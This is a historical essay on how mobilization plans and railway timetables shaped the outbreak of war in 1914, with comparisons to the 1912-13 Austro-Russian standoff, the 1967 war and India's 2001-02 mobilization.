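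In 1925 General Hermann von Staab, who had headed the General Staff's railway department, published a book arguing that the railways could have managed the turn. He set out in tables and charts how Germany could have moved four armies from the west to the east. Other railway experts can check these tables, which makes them better evidence than recollections. The timing also helps his case, because on the evening of 1 August the first day of mobilization had not begun and few of the 11,000 trains can have left. But Staab worked this out on paper more than a decade later, when blaming Moltke was popular among retired officers. Moving four armies also would not have solved the problem of supplying them on arrival, which was half of Moltke's objection.

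Moltke and Staab may both have been right, because Wilhelm had asked to send the whole army east, while Staab claimed only that four of the seven armies in the west could have gone there.

Their disagreement shows why it helps to separate physical limits from chosen ones. Physical limits, such as the number of trains Germany's railways could carry each day, depend on things like the number of tracks, the length of platforms and the hours it takes to load guns and horses, and no order can remove them during a crisis. Chosen limits come from earlier decisions about what to prepare for. They included the lack of a current eastern timetable and the hurry at Liège, which followed from the decision to go through Belgium and spare the Dutch.

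Limits that planners choose for themselves may still be hard to lift. In 1913 the German General Staff could have maintained its eastern deployment plan with some months' work. By the evening of 1 August 1914, deploying in the east without that plan would have meant improvising the movement of hundreds of thousands of men.

Van Evera traces such choices to the belief that attackers had the advantage. He argues that planners prepared only the options they thought safe to use, and that they would have wanted flexible plans for a limited deployment on one front if they had understood how strong defenders were. The same belief made improvising look more dangerous, because an attacking enemy could quickly exploit a muddled mobilization. At one point in the crisis, however, Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish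 first, although at other times he too wanted to move early.

### Conrad's reserve group

Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, tried to keep the kind of choice that Moltke had given up. He might have to fight Serbia alone or Serbia and Russia together, and in a crisis he might have to start mobilizing before he knew which. His staff therefore divided the army into three groups. The division counts come from Lein and from Kronenbitter, in *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)*.

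| Group | Infantry divisions | War with Serbia only | War with Serbia and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Group | About 28 | Not needed | Goes to Galicia to fight Russia |
| Minimal Group Balkan | 8 | Attacks Serbia | Defends the southern border |
| B-Group (the Second Army) | 12 | Joins the attack on Serbia | Goes to Galicia to fight Russia |

B-Group gave Conrad his flexibility, but only for a few days. He said repeatedly that he had to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight. Rauchensteiner explains that until then, the railways could stop or redirect B-Group's trains without losing much time. According to Rauchensteiner, Conrad reported to Emperor Franz Joseph in April 1914 that it would be best to send B-Group north before the fifth day, and that it had to go by the sixteenth day.

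Historians disagree about what Conrad's railway experts told him. Lein writes that they said they could switch plans up to fifteen days after mobilization began without causing delays. Rauchensteiner writes that they doubted this and that Conrad ignored them. Stone found a staff paper of December 1913 confirming the existing arrangements, which supports Lein's account.

The railway timetable gave every train a track and a time. It covered a war with Serbia, a war with Russia and a war with both. But according to Lein, neither Conrad nor the railway office had considered what to do if they had to carry out two of these plans at once, as happened in July 1914.

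Austria-Hungary ordered mobilization against Serbia on Saturday, 25 July. The army wanted to avoid the weekend and needed an "alarm period" to secure the borders and railways, so it made 28 July the first day of mobilization. Rauchensteiner notes that the men had even that day free to settle their private affairs. The fifth day was 1 August.

Conrad therefore still had time when Russia began to mobilize. On 29 July he told Franz Joseph in writing to expect war with the great powers within a day or two. On 31 July, when Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilization, he asked Colonel Johann Straub, the head of the railway office, whether B-Group could go to Galicia instead. Straub wrote in his logbook that this would be a "catastrophe" and that the railways could not do it. He proposed to let B-Group continue to the Serbian border and then bring it north, and promised that it would still reach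 Galicia in time. Conrad agreed. Rauchensteiner reports that he also ordered trains for the Balkans to take priority over trains for the Russian front where the lines were congested.

Some of the limits on the railways were physical. By Rauchensteiner's figures, they could run 108 trains a day as far as Lemberg, the main city of eastern Galicia, but only 45 a day beyond it. Across the whole deployment they had to move about 1.5 million men, a million horses and 200,000 tonnes of supplies. Most carriages lacked continuous brakes, which let a driver brake the whole train at once, so the planners assumed a speed of about 25 kilometers an hour. They also chose to hold faster trains to that speed, which was sensible because those trains would otherwise have upset the timetable.

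Straub also had reason to worry about his timetable. In May 1913 the army had discovered that Colonel Alfred Redl, a staff officer, was selling its plans to Russia. Conrad responded in the spring of 1914 by moving the unloading areas in Galicia further west. Some of the new stations had platforms too short for the standard military train of fifty carriages. The railway office did not have time to work all the changes into its schedules, and the staff did not plan to test them until the autumn.

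But very few of B-Group's roughly 240,000 men (assuming about 20,000 to a division) had left by the evening of 31 July. Only 31 trains had gone toward the Balkans on 30 July and 42 the next day. Rauchensteiner equates this with about four divisions, while Stone thinks only the leading parts of several divisions had gone, perhaps 15,000 men. Stone's figure seems more likely, since 73 trains would not have carried even one French corps.

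Straub objected that turning the rest around would split units, leaving one regiment of a brigade in Serbia and another in Galicia. Rauchensteiner accepts that the army could hardly have brought soldiers back to barracks after sending them off with flowers and brass bands. But he thinks it could have halted and redirected trains, which would have gained at least a week on the Russian front.

General Béla von Lengyel went further in a 1964 article. He argued that the lines A-Group would use were free for B-Group in the first days of August, because A-Group's trains were not due to start for Galicia until 7 August at the earliest and B-Group had a four-day head start in getting ready. Stone finds this argument unanswerable, and suspects that some staff officers wanted so badly to crush Serbia that they shaped the technical advice to suit that aim.

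Conrad had called for a war against Serbia for years, and Franz Joseph wanted Serbia beaten first. On 31 July Moltke, Bethmann Hollweg and Wilhelm all urged Vienna to put the Russian front first, without success. That day Conrad told Moltke that Russia might only be making threats, although two days earlier he had told Franz Joseph to expect war. Rauchensteiner thinks that Conrad, Straub and Straub's deputy misled readers about the episode after 1918, the two railwaymen partly out of loyalty to their old chief. Kronenbitter gives more weight to the rigid railway schedules, but he too mainly blames politics for the late turn to Galicia. On this evidence, keeping B-Group going south looks much more like a choice than a necessity.

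B-Group spent too little time in the south to defeat Serbia, whose army drove back the first invasion. According to Weapons and Warfare, two of B-Group's corps left for Galicia on 18 August and another on 24 August, while a fourth stayed in the Balkans. Conrad had meant B-Group to join an offensive on the left of his line, but the old timetable brought it to the right, and he invaded Russian Poland without it. By 11 September his armies were in general retreat and had lost about 350,000 men in less than a month of fighting.

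The trains were only one cause of this defeat. Lein also describes infantry attacking without artillery support, cavalry scouts failing to find the main Russian force, and an enemy with far more men. Still, Franz Joseph admitted in January 1915 that he had been wrong to put Serbia first.

On 31 July and 1 August, Nicholas told Wilhelm that technical reasons prevented him from stopping his mobilization, Straub told Conrad much the same about B-Group, and Wilhelm wrote to George V making the same claim. None of the recipients had a good way to check it. Conrad could at least have asked for the timetables, but a foreign government could only guess whether its rival was unable or unwilling to stop. The same problem could arise under an AI agreement if a government said it could not quickly take its chips off a training run.

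### The French ten-kilometer order

France tried to make its preparations look less threatening. On 30 July the cabinet allowed Joffre to deploy his covering troops, the frontier units that would shield the mobilization, but ordered them to stay about ten kilometers from the border. The ministers wanted to prevent clashes between patrols and, above all, to show Britain that France was not the aggressor.

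The order gave up only ten kilometers of ground, about as much as Joffre expected to lose through half a day's delay in calling up reservists. The government could also reverse it with a single order, and did so on 2 August.

The ten-kilometer order showed that French troops were not about to cross the frontier that day, but not how soon they would be able to, which mattered more to Moltke. France had been taking preliminary measures since 25 July and trying to hide them, and Van Evera finds that the Germans had noticed little of this by 28 July. The order did not slow these measures or delay the general mobilization that France ordered on the afternoon of 1 August. Even a much larger withdrawal would probably not have changed German plans, because Moltke meant to attack France however its troops behaved.

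The French order to keep troops back from the border was more useful in London. When Germany declared war on France on 3 August, it accused the French of air attacks that had not taken place, and French diplomats could cite the order in response. It is hard to tell how much this influenced the British cabinet, because German troops invaded Belgium the next morning.

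## The dispute over whether mobilization caused the war

By the evening of 1 August 1914, Russia, Austria-Hungary, France and Germany had all ordered general mobilization, and Germany had declared war on Russia. Historians have argued ever since over whether the mobilizations caused the war or merely came before it. The answer depends largely on what the men who gave the orders knew and wanted. There are three main explanations, and each predicts different evidence in the papers those men left.

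| Explanation | What the papers should contain | What might have kept the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: leaders did not grasp that mobilization meant war | Surprise at rivals' reactions; plans for talks after mobilization | Clear warnings |
| Compulsion: leaders grasped it, but felt the schedules forced them | Reluctance, and alarm that grows with each report of a rival's preparations | Slower or more flexible plans |
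| Choice: leaders accepted or wanted war, and the schedules set only its date | Willingness to fight before anyone mobilized; delays for political advantage | Different aims in at least one capital |

The same explanation need not fit every capital. British ministers could easily have been ignorant of something that German generals had planned for years.

### War by timetable

The best-known version of the compulsion argument comes from the British historian A.J.P. Taylor's 1969 book *War by Timetable*. According to RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011), histories of this kind described the outbreak as almost automatic. In these histories, once governments had ordered mobilization, with its complex railway movements, the military plans took most decisions away from the politicians. The American writer Barbara Tuchman made a similar argument in 1962, writing that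 heads of state tried to back away at the brink, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

Mobilization schedules did not dictate government decisions in the July crisis, since politicians could overrule them for a day or two and did so when they had a reason. On 1 August the Prussian war ministry was reportedly furious about the day Germany had lost by not mobilizing on 30 July. France kept its covering troops ten kilometers from the border. Russia announced its partial mobilization to Germany and Austria-Hungary, and Germany told France about some of its own early measures. William Mulligan likewise finds, in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (1914-1918-online), that in the last days of the crisis mobilization plans gave way to the political need to look like the side under attack.

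The idea that nobody meant to start the war has persisted, perhaps because, as the historian Marc Trachtenberg remarks in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, it excuses the political leaders of every country. The historian Stephen Schuker (2014) denied in *World War I Anniversary*, a centenary essay for Time magazine, that the world had blundered into the slaughter. But Lacey and Jones (2026) still titled their chapter on European thinking before the war "Blundering into Armageddon".

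### The belief behind the schedules

Van Evera's argument is harder to dismiss than Taylor's because he also asks why planners wrote such urgent schedules. He answers that soldiers and civilians across Europe believed attackers had the advantage in war. Some of their reasoning was very poor. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. If two thousand men attack one thousand and everyone fires once a minute, he reasoned, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute each, the margin rises to ten thousand. But the ratio is still two to one, and the defenders can shoot from a trench.

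Van Evera lists five dangers that follow when states believe that offense has the advantage. They adopt more aggressive foreign policies, because conquest looks easy and necessary for safety. They expect to gain more by moving first. They worry more about future shifts in power, so preventive war becomes more tempting. They take greater diplomatic risks, such as presenting rivals with a fait accompli, and they keep more secrets.

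He finds all five in 1914. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, wondered whether it was worth planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July partly to forestall mediation, which left other governments little time to warn Germany where its policy was leading. Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, apparently thought Russia could order general mobilization without Germany finding out at once. He and his officials were stunned when the German ambassador walked into the ministry on 31 July with one of the red mobilization posters.

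Belief in the offensive also made it harder for allies to restrain one another. Russia's war plans were all offensive, so Britain had no purely defensive measures to recommend. Grey, the British foreign secretary, later wrote that he could only "express pious hopes". If he had asked Russia not to mobilize, Sazonov would have replied that Germany was much readier for war and that delay was a tremendous risk. Grey thought that was a reasonable answer.

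This theory is attractive partly because it explains so many mistakes with one cause, which is also a reason for caution. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, point out the problem of testing a theory on a case that helped inspire it. The concepts of the security dilemma and the offense-defense balance draw heavily on 1914, so it is not surprising that they fit it well.

Evidence also suggests that Moltke, the German chief of staff, did not share the faith in a quick victory. Trachtenberg, drawing on work by the historian Stig Förster, reports that in 1905 Moltke expected even a war against France alone to be long and exhausting, and that some General Staff studies concluded it was impossible to surround and destroy the French army. The hopes of a quick victory that Moltke expressed to the Austro-Hungarians in 1912 are weak evidence to the contrary, because he needed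 them to hold off the Russians in the meantime and so had good reason to sound confident.

Moltke's pessimism weakens Van Evera's argument that Germans went to war because victory looked easy, but it does less to weaken his argument about haste. A general who doubts he can win quickly may still think he will certainly lose if he starts late. In his memorandum to Bethmann, written on 28 July and dated the next day, Moltke warned both that the war would ruin the civilization of almost all Europe for decades and that Germany would face disaster if its opponents could go on preparing undisturbed.

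### Who knew that mobilization meant war

Trachtenberg argued that the war was not inadvertent in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, a 1990–91 essay, and returned to the argument in the 2017 forum. He starts from the German plan, which required Germany to move as soon as Russian general mobilization began. He says this was common knowledge. If so, the leaders who ordered or encouraged mobilization knew they were risking war, and nobody lost control to the generals through ignorance.

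There is good evidence that Bethmann understood Germany could not wait long once Russia mobilized. About a week before Russia's general mobilization, he said that if war came, it would come from a Russian mobilization ordered in anger, before any negotiations. Germany could then hardly sit and talk, he said, because it would have to "strike immediately in order to have any chance of winning at all". He could understand this without knowing about the secret plan for Liège.

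The evidence on Sazonov is mixed. Van Evera thinks Russia mobilized without fully realizing what German mobilization involved. He cites the Italian historian Luigi Albertini, who found that Sazonov had gathered from German officials that their mobilization would not necessarily mean war. The Germans were certainly unclear, since they had let Russia think they would tolerate a partial mobilization, and in their ultimatum of 31 July they threatened to mobilize without explaining that an attack would follow.

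On 29 July Sazonov defended Russia's partial mobilization to the German ambassador, Friedrich von Pourtalès. He said that mobilization meant war in western Europe but was far from meaning war in Russia, whose army could stand under arms for weeks without crossing the frontier. Pourtalès reported these remarks the same day. They suggest that Sazonov understood this difference and wanted Germany to bear it in mind.

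Other Russians expected war with Germany whatever Russia did. Yanushkevich, the chief of the General Staff, later explained that he had considered it inevitable and thought that leaving the German front open would be a disaster. By then he had his own advice to defend, but Alexander Krivoshein, the agriculture minister, had already told Sazonov on 30 July that delay would lead to certain catastrophe. Both men might have been wrong about Germany, but neither thought mobilization was a harmless precaution.

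Trachtenberg also cites Russia's secrecy about its earlier measures, but this is weaker evidence. Armies hide preparations out of habit, and a government that only wanted a head start would hide them too.

The ignorance explanation fits Britain best. Grey understood that Germany would not want to give up what he called the advantage of time, but he did not know that German troops would invade Belgium on the third day of mobilization. Van Evera finds that British leaders spent much of the crisis on schemes for talks that assumed the armies could mobilize and then wait. He guesses that Germany did not correct them because its soldiers were protecting the secret of the Liège attack. If Grey had known, he would have had a strong reason to press Russia not to mobilize first, though Russia might not have listened.

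Trachtenberg shows that a frequently quoted statement by Bethmann was about Russia's partial mobilization, not its general one. Bethmann told the Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russian mobilization was not comparable to mobilization in western Europe, and that Austria had forced Russia into it. Berlin did not hear of the general mobilization until the next morning. Bethmann was also summarizing Sazonov's remarks to Pourtalès, almost word for word, and he then gave reasons for doubting them. The statement therefore does not support the conclusion drawn by the German historian Fritz Fischer, whose books of the 1960s put most of the blame for the war on Germany. Fischer took it as an admission that Russia's general mobilization need not have led to war, and other historians repeated the point.

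### Bethmann's telegram of 30 July

Until 29 July, Germany's policy, which the Germans called localization, was to let Austria-Hungary fight Serbia while the other powers stayed out. At three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann telegraphed Vienna to demand that it accept a negotiated settlement. He wrote that Germany would not let its ally drag it "wantonly and without regard to our advice, into a world conflagration".

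Bethmann had known for at least a week that a Russian general mobilization would mean war, so discovering this cannot explain why he changed course. In Trachtenberg's view, the Germans had thought Russia was bluffing, and Bethmann gave up localization when he learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered partial mobilization. A footnote in Trachtenberg's article leaves some room for doubt, citing a Bavarian diplomat's report from Berlin on 30 July that Bethmann was still unsure whether the Russian and French measures were a bluff.

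Van Evera offers another explanation, that German leaders were willing to fight France and Russia but not Britain as well, and tried to reverse course when they saw that they might have to. As late as 26 July, Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the German foreign office, was sure that Britain would stay neutral. On 29 July Grey warned the German ambassador that Britain would probably join a continental war.

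Both pieces of news date from 29 July, so the timing of the telegram does not show which mattered more. The phrase "world conflagration" perhaps points toward Britain, though Bethmann often spoke of a coming war that way. He may well have needed both shocks. In *The illusion of limited war* (2012, first published in 1969), Jarausch calls Bethmann's whole policy a calculated risk and includes Russia's general mobilization among the reasons it failed.

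If Russia's partial mobilization did influence Bethmann, the usual story that diplomats were moving toward a settlement until the armies interrupted them needs correcting. Trachtenberg thinks this story is largely right about Russia's general mobilization, but he adds that the diplomats had begun to move only because military measures had made war look likely. Russia's preparations convinced Germany that Russia was serious, but they could also convince Germany that Russia was so hostile that it would be better to fight now than in three years. Nobody could have known beforehand which effect would be stronger. Trachtenberg finds that Bethmann was pulled in both directions that night.

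Moltke consistently pressed for mobilization. Also on 30 July, he urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize against Russia, warning that every hour of delay gave Russia a longer start. Vienna therefore received advice from Berlin both to negotiate and to hurry. Van Evera writes that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization. That description fits the generals better than the chancellor, whose demand for negotiations in response to the same news is hard to reconcile with it.

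Bethmann told the Prussian ministers later on 30 July that all the governments were peaceable, "but control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling". This is probably the best contemporary evidence for compulsion. But he said it before Germany had mobilized and before he knew of Russia's general mobilization, so the main railway timetables had not yet taken effect. The loss of control had more to do with an ally that would not listen and a rival that would not back down, and he had helped to cause it by supporting Austria-Hungary so firmly. *What Can International Relations Theory Learn from the Origins of World War I?* (Lebow, 2014) finds that the leaders of 1914 tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else, which fits Bethmann rather well.

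### Did Germany want the war?

The political scientist Keir Lieber is the firmest recent defender of the choice explanation. *The New History of World War I* (Lieber 2007) argues that German leaders knowingly provoked the war in order to dominate the continent, and expected it to be long and bloody. In Lieber's view, they did not lose control of events or attack for fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, a slower Russian mobilization would have delayed the war but changed little else.

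Moltke provides the strongest evidence for Lieber's argument. At a meeting with Wilhelm II in December 1912, he called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". Jagow recalled after the war that Moltke had urged him in May 1914 to provoke a war before Russia finished rearming. When news of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin on 31 July, the Bavarian military attaché saw beaming faces and officers congratulating each other in the corridors of the war ministry.

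Jagow's letter of 18 July to the German ambassador in London fits Lieber's view less well. Jagow wrote that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by force of numbers. He did not want to provoke a war, but thought Germany should not back away from one if it came. Fischer used the letter as evidence that Germany thought the time had come to fight. Trachtenberg points out that Jagow drew the opposite conclusion, that Russia would probably stay out because it was not ready, and that Austria-Hungary could deal with Serbia alone.

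Van Evera's reading of German aims fits both halves of the letter. He thinks German leaders preferred peace to a war against Russia, France and Britain, but preferred a war against only Russia and France to peace, provided that Austria-Hungary fought beside them and the German public believed the cause was just. This is close to the choice explanation. He argues that his theory holds however aggressive German aims were, since belief in the offensive would also explain why Germany wanted to expand. But if the theory is compatible with any level of German aggression, evidence of how aggressive Germany was gives it little support.

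Trachtenberg's respondents in the 2017 forum argue the case against Germany. Dale Copeland considers the exact order of the German and Russian mobilizations a distraction, because he thinks Germany wanted a continental war and the others did not. He and Schuker think Germany's delays in the last days were mainly meant to put the blame on Russia. Trachtenberg answers the charge of preventive-war thinking with French examples. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better occasion, strategically, and the Russian attaché in Paris noticed "unconcealed joy" in the French General Staff. Schuker responds that outside Germany such thinking was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power in those countries.

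Schuker has the stronger argument about the crucial days, although the French president, Raymond Poincaré, is a difficult case for him. On 6 August Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate, because France would then soon face a German threat again. But German troops were already in Belgium by then, so his fear does not show that he had wanted the war to start.

Overall, the documents suggest that Moltke wanted war, while Bethmann and Jagow more likely accepted it than wanted it. Lieber's account overstates how united the German government was on 30 July. But even the government's more cautious members had taken a serious risk of war before Russia called up any reservists.

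### Why Russia did not play for time

In a 2014 discussion on the Cambridge Blog, the political scientist Jack Levy stressed Russia's growing military power and the fear it caused in Germany. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years and was building railways toward the German frontier. Levy and Mulligan have both examined why Russia, if time was on its side, did not delay a fight until about 1917.

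Yanushkevich answered that Germany would not allow it. He assumed that the Germans wanted a war because the Russian program was unfinished, so waiting would only let them choose the moment. Sazonov also worried about what Russia would lose in the meantime. He counted Serbia and Bulgaria as half a million bayonets guarding the Balkans, and feared that if Serbia fell, Bulgaria would follow and the Germans would reach the Black Sea.

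Russia's government also faced pressure at home. Trachtenberg cites the historian Dominic Lieven, who finds that much of the Russian press and upper class demanded support for fellow Slavs. Sukhomlinov, the war minister, took a hard line in official meetings but let Sazonov know through private channels how weak the army was. A minister who felt unable to admit weakness in front of his colleagues was very unlikely to propose three more years of concessions.

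Sazonov tried to gain a few days. On 27 July he spoke to Pourtalès of building a "golden bridge" for Austria, while telling his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. He may have been sincere about the bridge, since no government had worked out what a settlement might contain, but a conciliatory tone was also useful while the Russian army prepared.

Russian leaders chose to support Serbia, knowing it might mean war with Germany, and then hurried to mobilize because they thought the war was coming. Timetables alone therefore don't explain Russia's mobilization.

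### What the schedules still did

The strong timetable thesis fails because governments could delay, most of them knew roughly what they were risking, and several had accepted the risk before the trains moved. The schedules still mattered because they reduced the time to decide and made waiting look dangerous.

Germany responded faster as the decisions became more serious. Van Evera estimates that Germany took one and a half to two days to establish that Russia's secret preliminary measures had begun. It answered Russia's general mobilization within about twenty hours of the order, and only an hour and a quarter after reliable confirmation reached Berlin.

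Grey made his best offer on 31 July. He said that if Germany put forward a reasonable proposal and France and Russia refused it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. The offer would have given both sides a strong reason to compromise, but Albertini thought Grey had probably not even drafted the telegram containing it when Berlin learned of Russia's general mobilization. Albertini blamed Grey for thinking too slowly. But Grey had known about the Austrian ultimatum for only a week, and if Germany's war plan had allowed it to wait another week after Russia mobilized, his slowness might have done no harm.

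Waiting would have hurt Germany more than Russia. Russia could keep a mobilized army at the frontier for weeks, as Sazonov promised, and lose little. Germany had hoped to defeat France in those same weeks. Sazonov's promise could therefore have been entirely honest and still not have reassured Berlin at all. A delay of a few days mattered less, as Falkenhayn recognized at one point, so Germany could have waited for a diplomatic note, though probably not for a conference.

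Van Evera goes too far in concluding that if Europeans had understood the strength of the defense, the crisis would in all likelihood have been a minor disturbance that people soon forgot. Austria-Hungary would still have wanted to crush Serbia, and Russia would still have wanted to prevent it. But Germany could have let Russia finish mobilizing behind its own frontier, and there would have been time for an answer to Bethmann's demand of 30 July.

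If Russia had made no military preparations, Germany would probably not have attacked it that summer. Jagow expected a local war, and Bethmann had based his policy on getting one. To that extent, Russia's mobilization helped cause the larger war in 1914. But Russia could have held back only by abandoning Serbia to Austria-Hungary, and Moltke would have kept arguing for a war before 1917.

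## Mobilizations in 1912–13, 1967 and 2001–02

If mobilizing pushes governments toward war, the effect should appear in crises other than July 1914. In the winter of 1912–13, Russia and Austria-Hungary kept strengthened armies facing each other for about four months before both stood down. In 1967, Egypt and Israel faced each other for three weeks before Israel attacked. In 2001–02, India and Pakistan faced each other for ten months without going to war.

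### The standoff over Serbia, 1912–13

In October 1912 Serbia and its Balkan allies went to war with the Ottoman Empire, and Serbian troops reached the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary was determined to keep Serbia from gaining a port there. It reinforced its troops in Galicia, opposite Russia, and on 7 December Franz Joseph agreed to ready troops from two army corps in Bosnia, as Rauchensteiner recounts. Russia kept its oldest class of conscripts in uniform when they were due to go home, which gave it a larger army that winter without a general call-up of reservists.

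In November Nicholas II had proposed going further and mobilizing the Kiev district against Austria-Hungary. His prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, wrote in his memoirs that he warned the tsar that Russia's enemies would respond to a mobilization with war, whatever Russia called it, and suggested keeping the conscripts in service instead. Nicholas agreed. Kokovtsov was out of office by July 1914, when the ministers proposed a similar partial mobilization.

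The standoff ended on 11 March 1913. According to Mental Floss's *Austria-Hungary and Russia Stand Down*, Austria-Hungary agreed to demobilize in Galicia and Russia agreed to release the senior conscripts, which brought its army back to normal peacetime strength.

Prince Gottfried zu Hohenlohe-Schillingsfürst, a former Austro-Hungarian military attaché in St. Petersburg, opened the way to this deal. Kronenbitter's *Grenzen des Machbaren* ("The Limits of the Feasible") describes how his instructions surprised him. In early December the heir to the throne, Franz Ferdinand, had briefed him for a mission to intimidate Russia while Austria-Hungary prepared a war against Serbia. Two months later the archduke sent for him again and told him to stop the crisis from escalating. Austria-Hungary had kept its troops in Galicia throughout, so the Russians could not have learned of this change of policy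 by watching the troops.

Hohenlohe carried a personal letter from Franz Joseph to Nicholas. He presented the Austro-Hungarian preparations as defensive and said that Vienna might cancel some of them if Russia did the same. Mental Floss notes that the preparations were not strictly defensive, since the troops on the Serbian border were there to threaten Serbia. The offer still worked, and by 14 February Vienna had announced the mission's success, as reported in the New Zealand Times' *Austria and Russia* (1913). Both armies stayed in place for almost another month, until the terms were settled.

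The two sides could stand down fairly safely because neither had mobilized far. Russia had not started its general mobilization, so Germany had no reason to start its own, and neither side would put itself at a disadvantage by sending men home first. Nobody had set a deadline either. Vandenbroeck reports in *The Real Russian Origins of the First World War* that Sazonov told the German ambassador early in the crisis that Russia was open to compromise but would not accept an ultimatum again, having done so in 1909 over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia.

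Germany's attitude probably mattered at least as much. Moltke already wanted war that winter, but Germany vetoed military action against Serbia when Austria-Hungary proposed it in July 1913. A year later, Germany promised support. The peaceful end of the winter standoff may therefore have resulted more from German policy than from the mildness of the Russian and Austro-Hungarian measures.

### Israel's reservists, 1967

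Tal (2009), in *The Six Day War*, dates the start of the military countdown to 15 May 1967, when the first Egyptian tanks crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was moving regular soldiers, whom he could leave in the desert for months with little effect on daily life in Egypt. Israel had a small regular army and drew most of its wartime strength from reservists, and calling them up emptied factories, offices and shops.

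Prime Minister Levi Eshkol knew this and was slow to act. According to Sofer's *Eshkol's steel nerves*, Eshkol first refused a request from Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, to call up reserve units, and agreed only to a higher state of alert. As more Egyptian troops arrived, he agreed to the call-up. On the night of 22 May Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's sea route to the south, which Israel had said for ten years it would treat as an act of war.

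By 25 May Israel's commanders had convinced Eshkol that Egypt might attack at any moment. But his foreign minister, Abba Eban, was on his way to Washington, and Eshkol could hardly start a war before Eban had seen the American president. Eban returned with a request to give diplomacy more time. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *The Waiting Period* describes a General Staff meeting on 28 May at which some generals derided the "impotence" of not going to war. Eshkol persuaded them to wait. Because the long mobilization was straining the economy, the army sent some reservists home.

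Each time the United States asked Israel to wait, it was asking Israel to keep paying for its mobilization. Mobilization cost Egypt much less, so a stalemate suited Nasser. He could keep his troops in Sinai and the straits closed until Israel had to send its men home, and Israel would then face the same Egyptian army with fewer soldiers. Azure (2003) notes that both the army and the public wanted a prompt strike, and Eshkol's reputation for indecision dates from these weeks.

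But the cost did not force Israel to attack on a particular date. Israel gained time by releasing some of the men on 28 May, and could perhaps have rotated its reservists for some weeks more. The military outlook changed in the following days. Jordan signed a defense pact with Egypt on 30 May, and Iraqi troops began moving into Jordan the next day. The Israeli cabinet decided on war on 4 June, and the next morning Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

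This air attack explains much of the temptation to strike first. Aircraft are far easier to destroy on a runway than in flight, so whichever side struck first stood to gain an enormous advantage. Israel's air force also needed few reservists and could have attacked at almost any point in the crisis. Mobilizing the ground army limited how long Israel could wait, but the advantage of striking first in the air was a separate reason to attack early.

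*Striking First*, a 2006 RAND monograph, calls the 1967 war the archetype of a preemptive attack, launched to avert a coordinated assault by Israel's neighbors. Egypt's intentions are less certain than that suggests. Menachem Begin, who joined the Israeli cabinet four days before the attack, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove Nasser was about to attack. Israel also had a preventive motive, because it expected its position to worsen each week the straits stayed closed.

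### India's slow deployment, 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 five gunmen from militant groups based in Pakistan attacked the Indian parliament. They killed 11 people and injured 18, according to *Deterrence Adrift* (2016). India blamed the Pakistani security establishment and mobilized along the whole border in Operation Parakram.

India's doctrine at the time called for three strike corps to drive deep into Pakistan and destroy its army's reserves, as *Cold start* (2016) explains. The corps were based far from the border and took about three weeks to reach it. Pakistan is smaller and keeps its garrisons closer to the border. A former Indian corps commander told The Week (2021) that this proximity canceled out India's head start.

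The United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, used those weeks to press the Pakistani president, Pervez Musharraf, for concessions. On 12 January 2002 Musharraf banned the two groups that India blamed for the attack. In May gunmen killed more than thirty people at an Indian army camp in Jammu, and war again seemed close. Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, visited both countries in June and brought India a promise from Musharraf to permanently end militant crossings. In October India announced a "strategic relocation" of its troops and sent them home.

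Many Indian officers concluded that the army had mobilized too slowly and lost its chance before it was ready. That is probably right about the first three weeks. But the strike corps were in position by mid-January, and India then had nine months to attack. Slowness cannot explain why it held back during that time. Both sides' nuclear weapons, the American forces in Pakistan and Musharraf's repeated promises explain it better.

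The army nevertheless set out to mobilize faster, and in April 2004 it announced a doctrine known as Cold Start. Selected formations near the border would attack a weak point within days, while the rest of the army was still mobilizing. Maker, writing for the Stimson Center in 2010, describes the aim as making mobilization quicker and harder to detect. Pakistan would have days of warning instead of weeks. Foreign governments would also lose the time they had used in January 2002 to extract concessions from Musharraf.

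In *A Cold Start for Hot Wars*, Ladwig (2007) judged the doctrine still experimental, but expected politicians to face more pressure to use it in a crisis as the army became better at carrying it out. In 2002 an Indian prime minister could tell an angry public that the army was on its way, but with a faster army he would have to decide within days whether to use it.

For years Indian officials denied that the doctrine existed. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* quotes the army chief, V.K. Singh, saying in 2010 that "there is nothing called 'Cold Start'", though he added that India had been improving its mobilization. Maker thought the doctrine posed no near-term threat to Pakistan, but Pakistan could not safely rely on India's denials. In July 2010 Pakistan's foreign minister warned that his country would respond in force, and in 2011 it tested a short-range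 missile meant to carry nuclear warheads against advancing troops. India's attempt to mobilize a few weeks faster thus helped bring nuclear weapons closer to the start of any ground war.

India eventually found a faster way to strike Pakistan, from the air. In Operation Sindoor, in May 2025, it used missiles, aircraft and drones without first mobilizing the army, and the fighting lasted four days. Mehta (2025) complains that nobody involved seemed to remember the relevant lessons of Parakram.

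### How often fear of attack starts a war

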